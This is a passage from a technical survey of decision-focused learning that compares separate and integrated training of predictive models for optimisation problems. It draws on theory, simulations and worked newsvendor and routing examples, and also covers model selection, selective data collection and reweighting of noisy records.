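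With linear costs, multiplying every prediction by ten changes no decision, so unrealistic predictions can have the same decision loss as realistic ones. With other costs, they can even have a lower loss. If the newsvendor's solver orders whatever the model predicts, training on her costs drives the prediction to 18 papers, although average demand is 10. Eighteen is a good order, but it would mislead anyone who used it as a demand forecast to plan staff or paper supplies. When a model trained this way predicts implausible travel times, a dispatcher also can't spot mistakes by checking whether the times look realistic.

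Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DFF*, found that a neural network trained with SPO+ predicted less accurately than the model normally used by the ride-hailing company DiDi. The task was to divide a subsidy budget among 105 cities, using predictions of how effective subsidies would be in each. The distribution of true rates had two peaks, but the distribution of the network's predictions had only one. The network's mean squared error was 2.04, compared with 0.45 for DiDi's usual model, a set of boosted decision trees.

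Their remedy, decision-focused fine-tuning, keeps the existing model $M$ and multiplies each prediction by a correction that stays within a fixed range:

$$\tilde f(x)=\big[(1-\varepsilon)+2\varepsilon\,\sigma(g(x))\big]\,M(x).$$

Here $g$ is a neural network trained with SPO+, and the function $\sigma$ turns its output into a number between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a forecast of 32 minutes can become anything from 28.8 to 35.2, which is enough to change the van's route while keeping the forecast plausible. Yang and colleagues prove that the correction raises the root-mean-square error by at most $\varepsilon$ times the root-mean-square size of the original predictions. The original predictor can be any kind of model, because training changes only the correction.

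| DiDi subsidy problem | Normalised regret | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 2.54% | 0.45 |
| Neural network with SPO+ | 2.40% | 2.04 |
| Boosted trees with correction | 2.39% | 0.49 |

The corrected forecasts thus matched the SPO+ network's decisions with almost no loss of accuracy. When Yang and colleagues corrected DiDi's market simulator instead, regret fell by about a quarter, from 2.79 to 2.11 per cent, and the squared error barely changed. Raising $\varepsilon$ above 0.2 barely improved the decisions further and made the forecasts less accurate. In their synthetic tests, the correction reduced regret much less, by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

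A simpler response is to train on both goals. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest a weighted average of their loss and squared error, and Donti and colleagues say practitioners typically want a similar mix. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) combines the gradients instead of the losses. Its updates start midway between the directions of the two gradients and can turn towards that of the decision loss as training continues. The model also keeps updating where the decision loss is flat.

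A predictor trained on decision cost can still produce ordinary forecasts. Under the conditions of Elmachtoub and Grigas's theorem, the SPO+ prediction converges to the conditional mean. But a misspecified model can't predict the mean everywhere, so training it on decision cost will generally reduce its accuracy where errors matter least for the current decision.

### When the constraints change

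The dispatcher can reuse squared-error forecasts when a road closes, but a model trained on decision loss may make errors that were harmless only under the old constraints. Lee and colleagues tested this by training on routes from the top left of the grid to the bottom right, then evaluating on routes from the bottom left to the top right, with every vertical road reversed. The table shows normalised regret.

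| Method | Degree 2, old routes | Degree 2, new routes | Degree 8, old routes | Degree 8, new routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.14% | 0.14% | 15.4% | 14.0% |
| SPO+ | 0.12% | 9.4% | 4.4% | 43.4% |
| LAVA | 0.10% | 16.8% | 6.2% | 123.4% |
| PEAR | 0.10% | 0.32% | 4.2% | 21.4% |

The earlier example of errors that cancel at a junction suggests why. The predictions there were 5 minutes too high on the roads in and 5 minutes too low on the roads out. Once the vertical roads run the other way, a van that arrives from the left and turns upwards uses two overestimated roads, so the predicted time for its route is 10 minutes too long. Squared-error training penalises such errors even while they cancel, but SPO+ does not.

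The effect depends on the problem. Lee and colleagues also trained models for a knapsack that could hold half the items' total weight, then changed the capacity to 30, 70 or 90 per cent. At degree 8, PEAR still had much lower regret than squared error at every capacity. SPO+ did better than squared error at 30 and 70 per cent but worse at 90. In the portfolio problem, squared error had the lowest regret once investors could sell short, followed by PEAR. For example, when each holding could go as low as −10 per cent of the portfolio, regret was 119.9 per cent for squared error, 124.1 for PEAR and more than 129 for the other two methods.

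PEAR may hold up better than SPO+ partly because it adds back some of the error that doesn't affect the current decision. A planner could also retrain after each change, which would take under a minute for the small grid but might be too slow when a road closes an hour before departure. If she knows which closures are likely, she could include them in the training problems. Lee and colleagues trained on only one set of constraints at a time, so their tests don't show how much that would help.

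## Separate and integrated training compared

In Lee and colleagues' road-grid test, integrated training (also called decision-focused learning) gave a linear model a large advantage only when the true relation was strongly curved. Theoretical results are consistent with this. They also show that separate training can give better decisions when the model is correct, and that the amount of logged data affects how wrong a model must be before integrated training does better.

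### Estimating a threshold

Hu and colleagues begin with a problem that has one unknown number, $Y$. The covariate $X$ is uniformly distributed between $-1$ and $1$, and $Y$ is $X$ plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The planner chooses a decision $z$ between $-1$ and $1$ to minimise the expected value of $Yz$. If $z=1$ stands for the bridge and $z=-1$ for the motorway, $Y$ is half the extra time the bridge takes. The conditional mean of $Y$ is $f^*(x)=x$, so the bridge is the better road when $x$ is negative.

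The model class is $f_\theta(x)=x-\theta$, which contains the truth at $\theta=0$. For a given $\theta$, the solver picks the bridge whenever $x\le\theta$. If $\theta$ is positive, this is wrong for $x$ between 0 and $\theta$, and each wrong choice loses $2x$ on average. Since $X$ has density $\tfrac12$, the regret is

$$\int_0^\theta 2x\cdot\tfrac12\,dx=\tfrac12\theta^2,$$

and a negative $\theta$ gives the same result.

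The least-squares estimate of $\theta$ is the average of $x_i-y_i$ over the log, which equals minus the average noise. It has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the expected regret of separate training is $\sigma^2/(2n)$. With $\sigma=1$ and $n=100$, the expected regret is 0.005. The best rule has an average cost of $-0.5$, so this regret is 1 per cent of what the planner could gain.

Integrated training instead keeps the threshold whose decisions had the lowest average cost on the log. Its regret has no simple formula, so Hu and colleagues simulated both methods with $\sigma=1$, using 500 logs of each length from 32 to 2,048 observations. They fitted straight lines to regret against the number of observations, both on logarithmic scales. The slope was $-1.02$ for separate training and $-0.669$ for integrated training. Ten times as much data therefore cuts regret to about a tenth with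 separate training and about a fifth with integrated training.

The rate is slower because few observations help to choose between two nearby thresholds. The rules with thresholds 0 and $t$ make different decisions only when $x$ lies between them, which happens for about $nt/2$ of the observations. Their expected costs differ by $t^2/2$, but an estimate of that difference from the log has a standard error of about $\sigma\sqrt{2t/n}$. The standard error is larger than the difference until $t$ is roughly proportional to $n^{-1/3}$, which makes the regret proportional to $n^{-2/3}$.

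When training on decision cost, only about 50 of 1,000 observations affect the choice between thresholds of 0 and 0.1. Least squares weights every observation equally, even one at $x=0.9$. Because the model class fixes the slope of the line everywhere, a cost of $y$ recorded at any $x$ is evidence that $\theta$ is near $x-y$, but training on decision cost does not use this evidence.

The two methods differ most when there is no noise. Least squares then recovers the exact value of $\theta$ from one observation, while integrated training can only narrow the threshold to the interval between the largest negative and the smallest positive $x$ in the log. If it picks the lower end of that interval, as in Hu and colleagues' calculation, the expected regret is still 0.03 after ten observations.

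The two methods can also lead to the same decisions. Suppose the dispatcher's model takes only whether the morning is wet or dry as input and can predict any bridge time for each. Integrated training then picks, for each type of weather, the road with the lowest average time in the log. Separate training predicts that average and picks the same road. With linear costs, the methods can differ only if the model links its predictions for different covariate values, as a straight line does.

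### How near-ties affect the rate

For larger problems, Hu and colleagues describe how often two decisions nearly tie. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the gap in true mean cost between the best decision and the cheapest corner that is not optimal. Their margin condition requires that, for every $\delta>0$,

$$\mathbb P\big(0<\Delta(X)\le\delta\big)\le\Big(\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{B}\Big)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $B$ is a limit on the length of any feasible decision vector and $\gamma$ is a constant. The exponent $\alpha$ is larger when near-ties are rarer. In the threshold example the gap is $2|x|$, so a gap below $\delta$ has probability $\delta/2$, and $\alpha=1$. In the van example the gap is 6 minutes on dry mornings and 2 on wet ones, so it never falls below 2 and the condition holds for every $\alpha$.

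Suppose the model class contains the conditional mean and isn't too complex. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret then falls at least as fast as

$$n^{-\frac{1+\alpha}{2}}\ \text{ for separate training},\qquad n^{-\frac{1+\alpha}{2+\alpha}}\ \text{ for integrated training}.$$

The table shows how much of each bound remains when the log becomes ten times as long.

| $\alpha$ | Exponent, separate | Exponent, integrated | Bound remaining, separate | Bound remaining, integrated |
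|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 32% | 32% |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 10% | 22% |
| 2 | 3/2 | 3/4 | 3% | 18% |
| Very large | No limit | Close to 1 | Close to 0% | 10% |

The first row allows any number of near-ties. Earlier guarantees made no assumption about near-ties, so they could not distinguish the two methods.

The rate for separate training follows from how prediction errors change decisions. With a long log, the error $\varepsilon$ in the predicted means is typically proportional to $n^{-1/2}$. This error can change the decision only where the gap is about $\varepsilon$ or less, which happens on a share of occasions proportional to $\varepsilon^\alpha$. Each wrong decision loses about $\varepsilon$, so regret is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1+\alpha}$.

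This argument requires predictions that are accurate at almost every value of the covariates, not just on average. Hu and colleagues show that linear models and decision trees generally meet this requirement. The rate for integrated training depends on a different extra condition, that exact ties have probability zero.

Hu and colleagues prove that if we assume only that the model class can produce the best decision rule, no method can guarantee a faster rate in $n$ than the one for integrated training. Improved versions of integrated training therefore can't match separate training's rate under that assumption alone. Separate training has a faster guarantee because it assumes that the class contains the true conditional mean. This is a much stronger assumption, since many wrong predictors also lead to the right decisions.

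A flexible model makes the assumption easier to meet but converges more slowly. Hu and colleagues construct a separate-training method with the exponent $\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+p)$, where $p$ is the number of covariates and the conditional mean has roughly $\beta$ derivatives. With two derivatives, five covariates and $\alpha=1$, the exponent is $4/9$, compared with 1 for a correct model with a fixed number of parameters.

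### A bend in the line

Suppose the model in the threshold example is slightly wrong because mean costs rise 20 per cent faster on the right, so that $f^*(x)=x$ for negative $x$ and $1.2x$ for positive $x$. The best threshold is still 0. Least squares can only shift a line of slope 1 up or down. It shifts the line up to fit the higher costs on the right, so its threshold converges to $-0.05$, and a regret of $0.05^2/2=0.00125$ remains however long the log is. Integrated training still converges to a threshold of 0.

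The next table gives approximate expected regret, in thousandths, for $\sigma=1$. The integrated training figures use a standard large-sample approximation, $0.53/n^{2/3}$, which is nearly the same with and without the bend.

| Observations | Separate, straight relation | Separate, bent relation | Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 6.5 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
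| 100,000 | 0.005 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

When the model is misspecified, training on squared error gives lower regret than integrated training until the log reaches about 8,000 observations. If the bend were twice as large, integrated training would give lower regret from about 900 observations. Knowing that the model is wrong is therefore not enough to choose between the methods. The choice also depends on how wrong it is relative to the noise and the length of the log.

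Integrated training reaches zero regret here because a single threshold is still the best rule. If the true relation crossed zero twice, every threshold would give the wrong decision for some inputs. Integrated training would then converge to the best threshold, while separate training might converge to a worse one.

### Three models of one road network

Hu and colleagues tested these ideas on their five-by-five road grid with five covariates. The mean cost of each road was a constant plus a weighted sum of 31 terms, which were the covariates and every product of two or more different covariates. Random noise moved each cost by up to 25 per cent in either direction. They drew 50 logs of each length, with lengths between 50 and 1,000 observations.

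They could not solve the exact integrated problem at this size, so they used SPO+ instead. They trained three kinds of model with each method.

| Model | Relation to the true mean costs | Lower regret |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in the 31 terms | Contains them | Squared error |
| Linear in the five covariates | Leaves out all the products | SPO+ |
| Gaussian kernel, a flexible smooth model | Can approximate them closely | Squared error |

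SPO+ did better only when the linear model was wrong, and even then its regret could remain high. The kernel model trained on squared error did only slightly worse than the correct linear model, and its regret approached zero. A planner using the wrong linear model could therefore have gained more by changing the model than by changing the training loss.

The comparison is imperfect because the rates describe a different method from SPO+, which minimises a substitute loss. The theorem showing that SPO+ recovers the conditional mean requires costs to have a positive density everywhere, and bounded noise violates this condition. Some of SPO+'s disadvantage when the model is correct may therefore come from the substitute loss. Hu and colleagues also switched to an approximate gradient method for kernel models with more than 500 observations, because the exact SPO+ solution took too long to compute.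 The two methods gave similar results on shorter logs.

Hu and colleagues make the more basic objection that SPO+'s guarantee holds only when the model class is correct, which is when they would expect separate training to do better anyway. But SPO+ can still work without the guarantee, and it beat squared error when they used a misspecified linear model.

Sometimes a planner wants a simple model even though she knows it is wrong. For example, a hospital that has to explain how each input affects a decision may not be able to use anything more complicated than a decision tree with a few branches. Hu and colleagues consider integrated training attractive in such cases because it aims for the best decisions the simple model can produce.

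### Costs that are not linear

The rates above apply to linear costs, where decisions jump from one corner to another. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, from 2023, compares the methods when the expected cost is smooth and the decision changes gradually. Separate training there instead fits a whole probability distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The solver then minimises the expected cost under that distribution. Integrated training uses the same family of distributions but chooses the parameters whose decision had the lowest average cost on the log, while sample average approximation (SAA) uses no model.

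If the family contains the true distribution, the regret of all three methods falls in proportion to $1/n$, so the paper compares the distribution of $n$ times the regret as the log grows. In this limit, separate training is no more likely than integrated training to exceed any given amount of regret, and integrated training is no more likely to exceed it than SAA.

The example of a newsvendor with five products shows where the differences come from. Each paper she is short costs her 9, and each one left over costs her 1. Daily demand for each product is independent and normal, with a known standard deviation of 5 and an unknown mean that is the same for all five. The best order for each product is the mean plus 6.4. With 100 days of data, large-sample formulas give these results.

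| Method | Order for each product | Expected regret, all five products |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Average of all 500 demands, plus 6.4 | 0.04 |
| Integrated | 0.9 quantile of all 500 demands | 0.13 |
| SAA | 0.9 quantile of that product's 100 demands | 0.64 |

Near the best order, regret is proportional to the squared error in the order, so the most precise estimate gives the lowest regret. For normal demand, the 0.9 quantile can be estimated more precisely from the sample average than from the sample's own 0.9 quantile, whose variance is about 2.9 times as large. The general result rests on the Cramér–Rao bound, which implies that no standard estimator has a smaller variance than maximum likelihood in large samples. Integrated training beats SAA here because it uses the products' shared mean. With only one product, it would choose the same order as SAA. All three regrets are small compared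 with the lowest possible expected cost of about 44 a day.

If the family doesn't contain the true distribution, the ranking of the methods reverses as the log grows. The regret of SAA still goes to zero. Integrated training converges to the best decision that the family can produce, while separate training converges to a decision that is no better and may be worse. The added cost can be small. For the newsvendor with uniform demand, the normal model gives an order of 17.4 instead of 18, which raises the expected cost by only 1 per cent.

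The ranking of SAA applies only without covariates. If a rule could assign any decision to any covariates, minimising the average cost on the log would match each past occasion with its best decision in hindsight, which would give no guidance for a new occasion. With covariates, the paper therefore compares only separate and integrated training, and finds that they rank in the same order as without covariates.

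In this theory the solver receives the whole demand distribution, so the theory doesn't support giving a newsvendor's solver a squared-error forecast as if it were certain demand. Least squares and maximum likelihood estimate the same mean when errors are normal with constant variance, but the mean alone leaves out how demand varies around it.

### Degrees of misspecification

Taken literally, the 2023 result means that even the smallest flaw in a model reverses the ranking of the two methods once the log is long enough. It doesn't show which method is better when the model is slightly wrong and the log is of ordinary length. Two papers from 2025 address this case for smooth, nonlinear costs.

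*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the distance between the true distribution and the model family shrinks in proportion to $n^{-a}$ as the sample size $n$ grows. This assumption is meant to keep the model's error comparable in size to the sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, and not to describe real data. The result depends on whether $a$ is above, at or below one half.

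| | Mild, $a>\tfrac12$ | Balanced, $a=\tfrac12$ | Severe, $a<\tfrac12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of the decision | Negligible | Largest for separate, none for SAA | Largest for separate, none for SAA |
| Variance of the decision | Smallest for separate, largest for SAA | Smallest for separate, largest for SAA | Negligible |
| Lowest regret | Separate | Depends on the problem | SAA |

Integrated training comes between the other two in every case with a fixed order, though it can tie with either of them.

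The newsvendor's five products show why one half is the dividing line. Suppose their true means differ slightly, but her model still assumes they are equal. With 100 days of data, separate training and SAA have the same expected regret if the true means typically lie about 0.8 papers from their common average. With 10,000 days, that distance is about 0.08 papers. With a hundred times as much data, SAA therefore overtakes separate training at a tenth of the model error. Integrated training is never the best of the three in this example, whatever the distance, because it has essentially the same bias as separate training and more variance.

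It did come first in Lan and colleagues' own simulations of the balanced case. They also used a newsvendor with several products, but with mean demands in the ratio 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a surplus that cost five times as much as a shortage. They distorted the true distribution in two ways, and in both, separate training had the lowest regret with mild misspecification and SAA had the lowest with severe misspecification, as the theory predicts.

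The kind of error matters as well as its size. Lan and colleagues derive the bias from how much each observation moves the decision under each method. For the newsvendor, a higher demand observation raises the separate method's order in proportion to the increase. SAA's order depends on how many demands lie above it, not how far above. Bias arises when the true distribution departs from the model in a way that affects the two orders differently, for example by having a heavier upper tail.

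Some departures from the assumed model are almost harmless. Suppose a model assumes normal outcomes with unknown mean and variance 1, but the true density is the standard normal density multiplied by $1+tz$, where $t$ is small, and set to zero where that factor is negative. The true density isn't normal, but it is very close to the normal density with mean $t$ and variance 1. Maximum likelihood finds this shift in the mean, and the remaining error has a negligible effect on the decision.

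In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) keep the true distribution fixed and derive bounds that hold for logs of any length $n$. They divide regret into three parts. The first remains even with unlimited data and is never larger under integrated training than under separate training. The second shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ and is zero under integrated training. The third shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and is smaller under separate training if the model is correct or close to it.

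The second part exists because separate training converges to parameters that don't minimise the expected cost. The slope of the cost isn't zero there, so a small error in the parameters raises or lowers the cost in proportion to the error. Integrated training converges to the parameters with the lowest expected cost the model can reach, where the slope is zero and a small error has only a second-order effect. The extra first-order term in separate training averages to zero in the limit, so it makes the results more variable but not worse on average.

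Elmachtoub and colleagues find that when the model is nearly correct, separate training can still reduce the chance of extremely large regrets. For a range of regrets between moderate and extreme, they do not establish that either method is generally better.

Their bounds apply to logs of any length but are less useful for short ones. They compare probabilities, with error terms that can grow as fast as $q^{9/4}/\sqrt n$ for a model with $q$ parameters and $n$ observations. Even if the unstated constant is 1, a model with ten parameters needs about 32,000 observations before such a term drops below 1 and the bound becomes informative. The results explain why the ranking changes gradually, but a planner with a few hundred observations can't use them to choose a method.

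### Straight lines and strongly curved costs

Most of the experiments that favour integrated training on linear problems use artificial data. The original SPO+ experiments set the pattern with a five-by-five road grid, five covariates and logs of 100, 1,000 or 5,000 observations. The mean cost of road $j$ was

$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(Bx)_j+3\Big)^{d}+1,$$

where $B$ was a random matrix of zeros and ones and the degree $d$ was 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The predictors trained on SPO+, squared error and absolute error were always linear in $x$, so raising the degree made the model more wrong.

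At degrees 1 and 2, these three methods performed about equally well, with squared error slightly ahead when the costs were noisy. At higher degrees, SPO+ generally had the lowest regret. A similar experiment with portfolios of 50 assets gave the same pattern, but SPO+ needed higher degrees to gain a clear lead.

Degree 8 is an extreme test. For a road that depends on two of the covariates, moving their sum from one standard deviation below its mean to one above roughly doubles the road's mean cost at degree 2, but makes it about 31 times as high at degree 8. Few people who plotted such data would fit a straight line in the original covariates. Obvious first steps would be to take logarithms, add squares and products, or use a flexible regression method.

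The same experiments included random forests, a more flexible method, trained separately for each road without using the decision problem. They usually did worst with 100 or 1,000 observations. But at degrees 6 and 8 they already beat linear least squares with 1,000 observations, and with 5,000 they did about as well as the linear SPO+ model. Integrated training therefore worked better when the linear model was badly wrong and there were few observations, but a better model trained on prediction error caught up when there were more.

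The grid tests in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* agree at degree 1, where linear least squares was already close to the best possible. At degree 8, better predictions could have removed much of its loss, but the tests don't show how much of that reduction a linear model could achieve with different training.

Fewer comparisons use real data, and those that do often change more than the training loss. In Yang and colleagues' test on DiDi's subsidy problem, a neural network trained with SPO+ had about 6 per cent less regret than boosted trees trained to predict accurately. This gain was much smaller than the one on Lee and colleagues' strongly curved grid. Yang and colleagues' test doesn't isolate the effect of the training loss, because the two methods also used different kinds of model.

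Donti and colleagues' electricity scheduling test is a closer comparison because it continued training the same network on decision cost, which reduced that cost by more than a third. But the test favours integrated training, both because shortage and surplus have very unequal costs and because the distribution of demand is deliberately wrong. The result doesn't show how integrated training would compare with separate training that fitted a more realistic distribution.

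## Improving decisions while prediction and optimisation stay separate

In Hu and colleagues' road-grid test, a planner with the wrong linear model could have gained more by switching to a better model than by changing the training loss. Comparing candidate models by their decision cost can help her find a better one, even if she trains them all on squared error.

### Choosing a model by the cost of its decisions

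Researchers have commonly chosen a prediction method by a measure of predictive quality, without reference to a specific decision, according to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025). The alternative is to fit several models by squared error, run the solver on their predictions for a validation set, and keep the model whose decisions have the lowest cost. Comparing 20 models on 500 validation mornings takes 10,000 solver calls but doesn't require differentiating through the solver.

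Two models can have the same expected squared error even though one leads to worse decisions. The motorway takes 30 minutes, and the bridge averages 32 on wet mornings. Models that predict 28 and 36 minutes for the bridge on those mornings are both 4 minutes off the average, so both have an expected squared error of 352. But with the first model the van takes the bridge, which is slower on average, and with the second it takes the motorway.

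*Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar construction to prove that eliminating models by squared error can fail to remove a worse model, however much data arrives. Eliminating them by decision loss removes every worse model after a finite number of observations, with any probability below 1 that the planner chooses. The proof requires a finite list of models and a minimum gap in expected decision loss between the best models and the rest.

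With limited data, however, decision cost is often the noisier criterion. As in training on decision cost, only the occasions when two models lead to different decisions help to compare them. Suppose model A is exactly right and model B is always 4 minutes too low. On 5 per cent of mornings A predicts 32 minutes for the bridge and B predicts 28, and on all others both models lead to the same choice of road. A validation set of 400 mornings then contains about 20 on which the choices differ. If it contains exactly 20, B has the lower average cost when the bridge jams on four or fewer of them, which happens 24 per cent of the time, and the models tie another 18 per cent of the time. To cut the chance that B looks better to about 5 per cent, the dispatcher would need about 200 disagreements, or 4,000 mornings.

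Squared error uses all 400 mornings. If bridge times have a standard deviation of 18 minutes around their mean, B has the lower squared error only about 1 per cent of the time. A reasonable compromise is to choose by decision cost when the models often lead to different decisions, and by squared error when they rarely do.

Validation can also lead to a poor choice when data are scarce. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) considers clinical predictions that borrow information from patients with different covariates, using a weight. K-fold validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, is an easy way to choose that weight. In one example, however, the resulting maximum regret (the largest regret across all the situations considered possible) could be nearly double that of the best weight.

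Wan and colleagues add that training models on one loss and eliminating them based on another biases the selection and invalidates convergence guarantees. Comparing average decision costs is still fair when the list of fitted models is fixed and the validation data are fresh. But the comparison can only choose from that list, and training on squared error may not have produced the model that leads to the best decisions.

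### Collecting data where the decision is in doubt

Outcomes can be expensive to observe. If the dispatcher has to pay a driver to time the bridge, she should ask which mornings are worth timing. The usual answer is those with the most uncertain predictions, but Liu recommends those where the uncertainty could change the decision. For each value $x$ of the covariates, she can stop once

$$r(x)<d\big(\hat f(x)\big),$$

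where $r(x)$ is the radius of a confidence region around the prediction and $d$ is the distance to degeneracy, the smallest change in the prediction that would alter the decision.

Since the motorway always takes 30 minutes, the distance is 6 minutes on dry mornings, when the bridge averages 24, and 2 minutes on wet ones. (If both roads were uncertain, she would divide these gaps by $\sqrt2$.) Bridge times have a standard deviation of 12 minutes on dry mornings and 18.3 on wet ones. After $n$ mornings, the radius of a 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1.96 standard deviations divided by $\sqrt n$. If the recorded averages are close to the true ones, she can stop after 16 dry mornings but needs 323 wet ones. These numbers are optimistic, because the approximation is rough for 16 mornings and checking the rule every day needs a wider interval, since each check is another chance to stop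 by luck.

The rule also doesn't account for how much time a wrong choice wastes. It requires twenty times as many timings on wet mornings, when taking the wrong road adds 2 minutes on average, as on dry mornings, when it adds 6. A dispatcher who pays for each timing may do better to accept some doubt about which road is faster when the difference is small.

The margin-based method of Liu, Grigas and colleagues applies this idea to occasions that arrive one at a time. They observe every outcome during a warm-up period, then work in batches that double in size. Within a batch, they observe an outcome only if the current prediction's distance to degeneracy is below a threshold. At the end of each batch, they refit the model and, from the second batch on, lower the threshold. They refit using only that batch's outcomes and choose among models that came close to the best fit in every earlier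 batch.

They compared this with ordinary random sampling over 30 paired trials, giving both methods the same number of observed outcomes. The table shows the results for models trained on squared error. A ratio above 1 means that random sampling had higher regret.

| Problem | Outcomes observed | Ratio of regrets | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-by-three road grid | 5,000 | 5.2 | 3.8 to 7.3 |
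| Five-by-five road grid | 5,000 | 1.65 | 1.42 to 1.93 |
| Pricing three items | 288 | 0.80 | 0.46 to 1.51 |

The road problems suited the method. The linear model was correct, and 97 per cent of occasions on the small grid and 85 per cent on the large one came from regions where the best route was clear. In the pricing problem, a linear model had to fit exponential demand, and neither way of sampling showed an advantage in the test. When a model is misspecified, choosing where to sample also changes which line fits best, and the new line does not necessarily lead to better prices. Only about 88 of the 288 pricing outcomes came after the warm-up, so the method also had little chance to help.

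Liu and colleagues prove that selective sampling can reduce the number of outcomes needed for squared-error training. In one example, it needs at most 10,225 outcomes to reach an accuracy for which ordinary least squares needs at least 19,962. In the proof, however, the planner screens the covariates of about 268 million occasions to find those outcomes. The experiments show gains with far fewer occasions screened.

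Computing the distance to degeneracy can be slow when the feasible set is complicated. The direction-based method of Wan and colleagues avoids the solver when choosing what to observe. Since multiplying every predicted cost by the same positive number never changes the decision, they scale each prediction to length 1 before measuring how far the candidate models disagree:

$$U(x)=\max_{f,g}\left\lVert\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}-\frac{g(x)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert}\right\rVert .$$

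The maximum is over all pairs of models still under consideration. Here is the measure for three pairs of predictions of the travel times on two roads.

| Predictions | Ordinary distance | Difference in direction | Same road? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(10,12)$ and $(20,24)$ | 15.6 | 0 | Yes |
| $(10,12)$ and $(12,10)$ | 2.8 | 0.18 | No |
| $(10,12)$ and $(1,12)$ | 9 | 0.60 | Yes |

Ordinary distance gives the highest priority to the first pair, where more data could not change the road. Direction correctly gives that pair no priority, but it ranks the third pair above the second, although only the models in the second pair disagree about the road. The measure doesn't include the feasible set, so it can't show whether a change of direction crosses a boundary.

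The full procedure randomly picks what to observe, with probabilities proportional to $U(x)$, and gives rarely picked cases more weight to compensate. After each observation, it drops the models whose weighted average loss is well above the lowest. That loss can be squared error or decision loss, and Wan and colleagues tried both.

One test used more than 60,000 patient records to decide who has cardiovascular disease, with a missed case counted three times as heavily as a false alarm. Using decision loss instead of squared error to choose which models to drop reduced the decision cost substantially, and measuring disagreement by direction gave a moderate further improvement. The advantage over squared error grew as the penalty for missed cases rose. However, all five candidate models had been trained with SPO+ rather than as ordinary regressions.

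The other test is closer to an ordinary pipeline. It assigned each of five writing tasks to one of four language models, using simple averages of human quality scores as predictors. Selecting a predictor by squared error gave accurate scores but did not settle on the one that produced the best assignments. The data covered only 50 short texts, with a fifth used for testing.

### Tracing bad decisions to bad records

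A large log may still contain some incorrect records. In *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, Zhang, Amin and Perakis assume that the planner also has a small set of records she trusts. They use these trusted records to find which training records lead the solver to bad decisions, give those training records less weight, and refit the same model with the same squared-error loss.

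The method combines two older tools. In a linear programme, the reduced cost of an edge leading away from the chosen corner is the predicted increase in cost per unit moved along it. The corner is optimal when no reduced cost is negative. An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one training record had slightly more weight. Together they show how extra weight on record $j$ would change a reduced cost on a trusted occasion. For a linear model trained on squared error, the answer is

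$$-\,\delta^\top\big(\hat f(x_j)-\tilde y_j\big)\;x_v^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}x_j .$$

Here $\delta$ is the direction of the edge, $\tilde y_j$ is the recorded outcome and $x_v$ contains the trusted occasion's covariates. The last factor measures how similar the two occasions' covariates are, where $\hat\Sigma$ is the average of $x_ix_i^\top$ over the log.

If the solver's decision on the trusted occasion was right, a record that raises the reduced cost is helpful because it makes the decision more secure. If the decision was wrong, the same effect counts with the opposite sign. Averaging these effects over the trusted occasions gives each record a score $\Psi_j$, and its new weight is proportional to $e^{\lambda\Psi_j}$, with $\lambda=0.05$ in the tests. For each occasion the method uses the edge whose boundary is closest. A refined version limits this choice after a wrong decision to edges that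 would have lowered the true cost.

Suppose the log has ten dry mornings. The bridge took 20 minutes on all of them, but somebody entered one as 180. The model predicts the average, 36 minutes, so the van takes the motorway. The bridge took 20 minutes on one trusted dry morning, so the motorway was the wrong choice. The similarity factor is 1 because all the mornings have the same covariates. Extra weight on the faulty record would raise the reduced cost of switching to the bridge at a rate of $180-36=144$, and extra weight on a correct one would lower it at a rate of 16. Flipping the signs gives scores of $-144$ and $16$, and the weights are proportional to $e^{-7.2}$ and $e^{0.8}$. The faulty record now has almost no weight, so the refitted model predicts 20 minutes and the van takes the bridge.

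If the bridge had been jammed on that one trusted morning, the motorway would have looked like the right choice, and the method would have given the faulty record nearly all the weight. The method therefore needs enough trusted occasions for such chance events to average out.

Zhang and colleagues added random noise to 20 or 30 per cent of the training records in simulated problems and measured average decision loss on clean test data over 100 runs. The table shows some of these losses, which are comparable only within a column.

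| Training method | Random linear programmes | Road grid | Road grid, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.356 | 1.003 | 1.432 |
| Trusted records only | 0.418 | 0.999 | 1.421 |
| One round of reweighting | 0.353 | 0.983 | 1.396 |
| Five rounds of reweighting | 0.345 | 0.944 | 1.451 |
| No added noise | 0.279 | 0.851 | 1.345 |

With a linear model on the road grid, five rounds removed 39 per cent of the loss caused by the noise, compared with only about 15 per cent for the random programmes. Decision-focused fine-tuning with SPO+ on the trusted records gave a loss of 1.004 on the grid, no better than equal weights. When the true relation was curved and the model stayed linear, reweighting removed about half of the damage.

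With the neural network, five rounds of reweighting did worse than none. Zhang and colleagues suspect that errors in the influence approximation build up over the rounds. The one-round version, which adds a multiple of the score to the weights, still helped.

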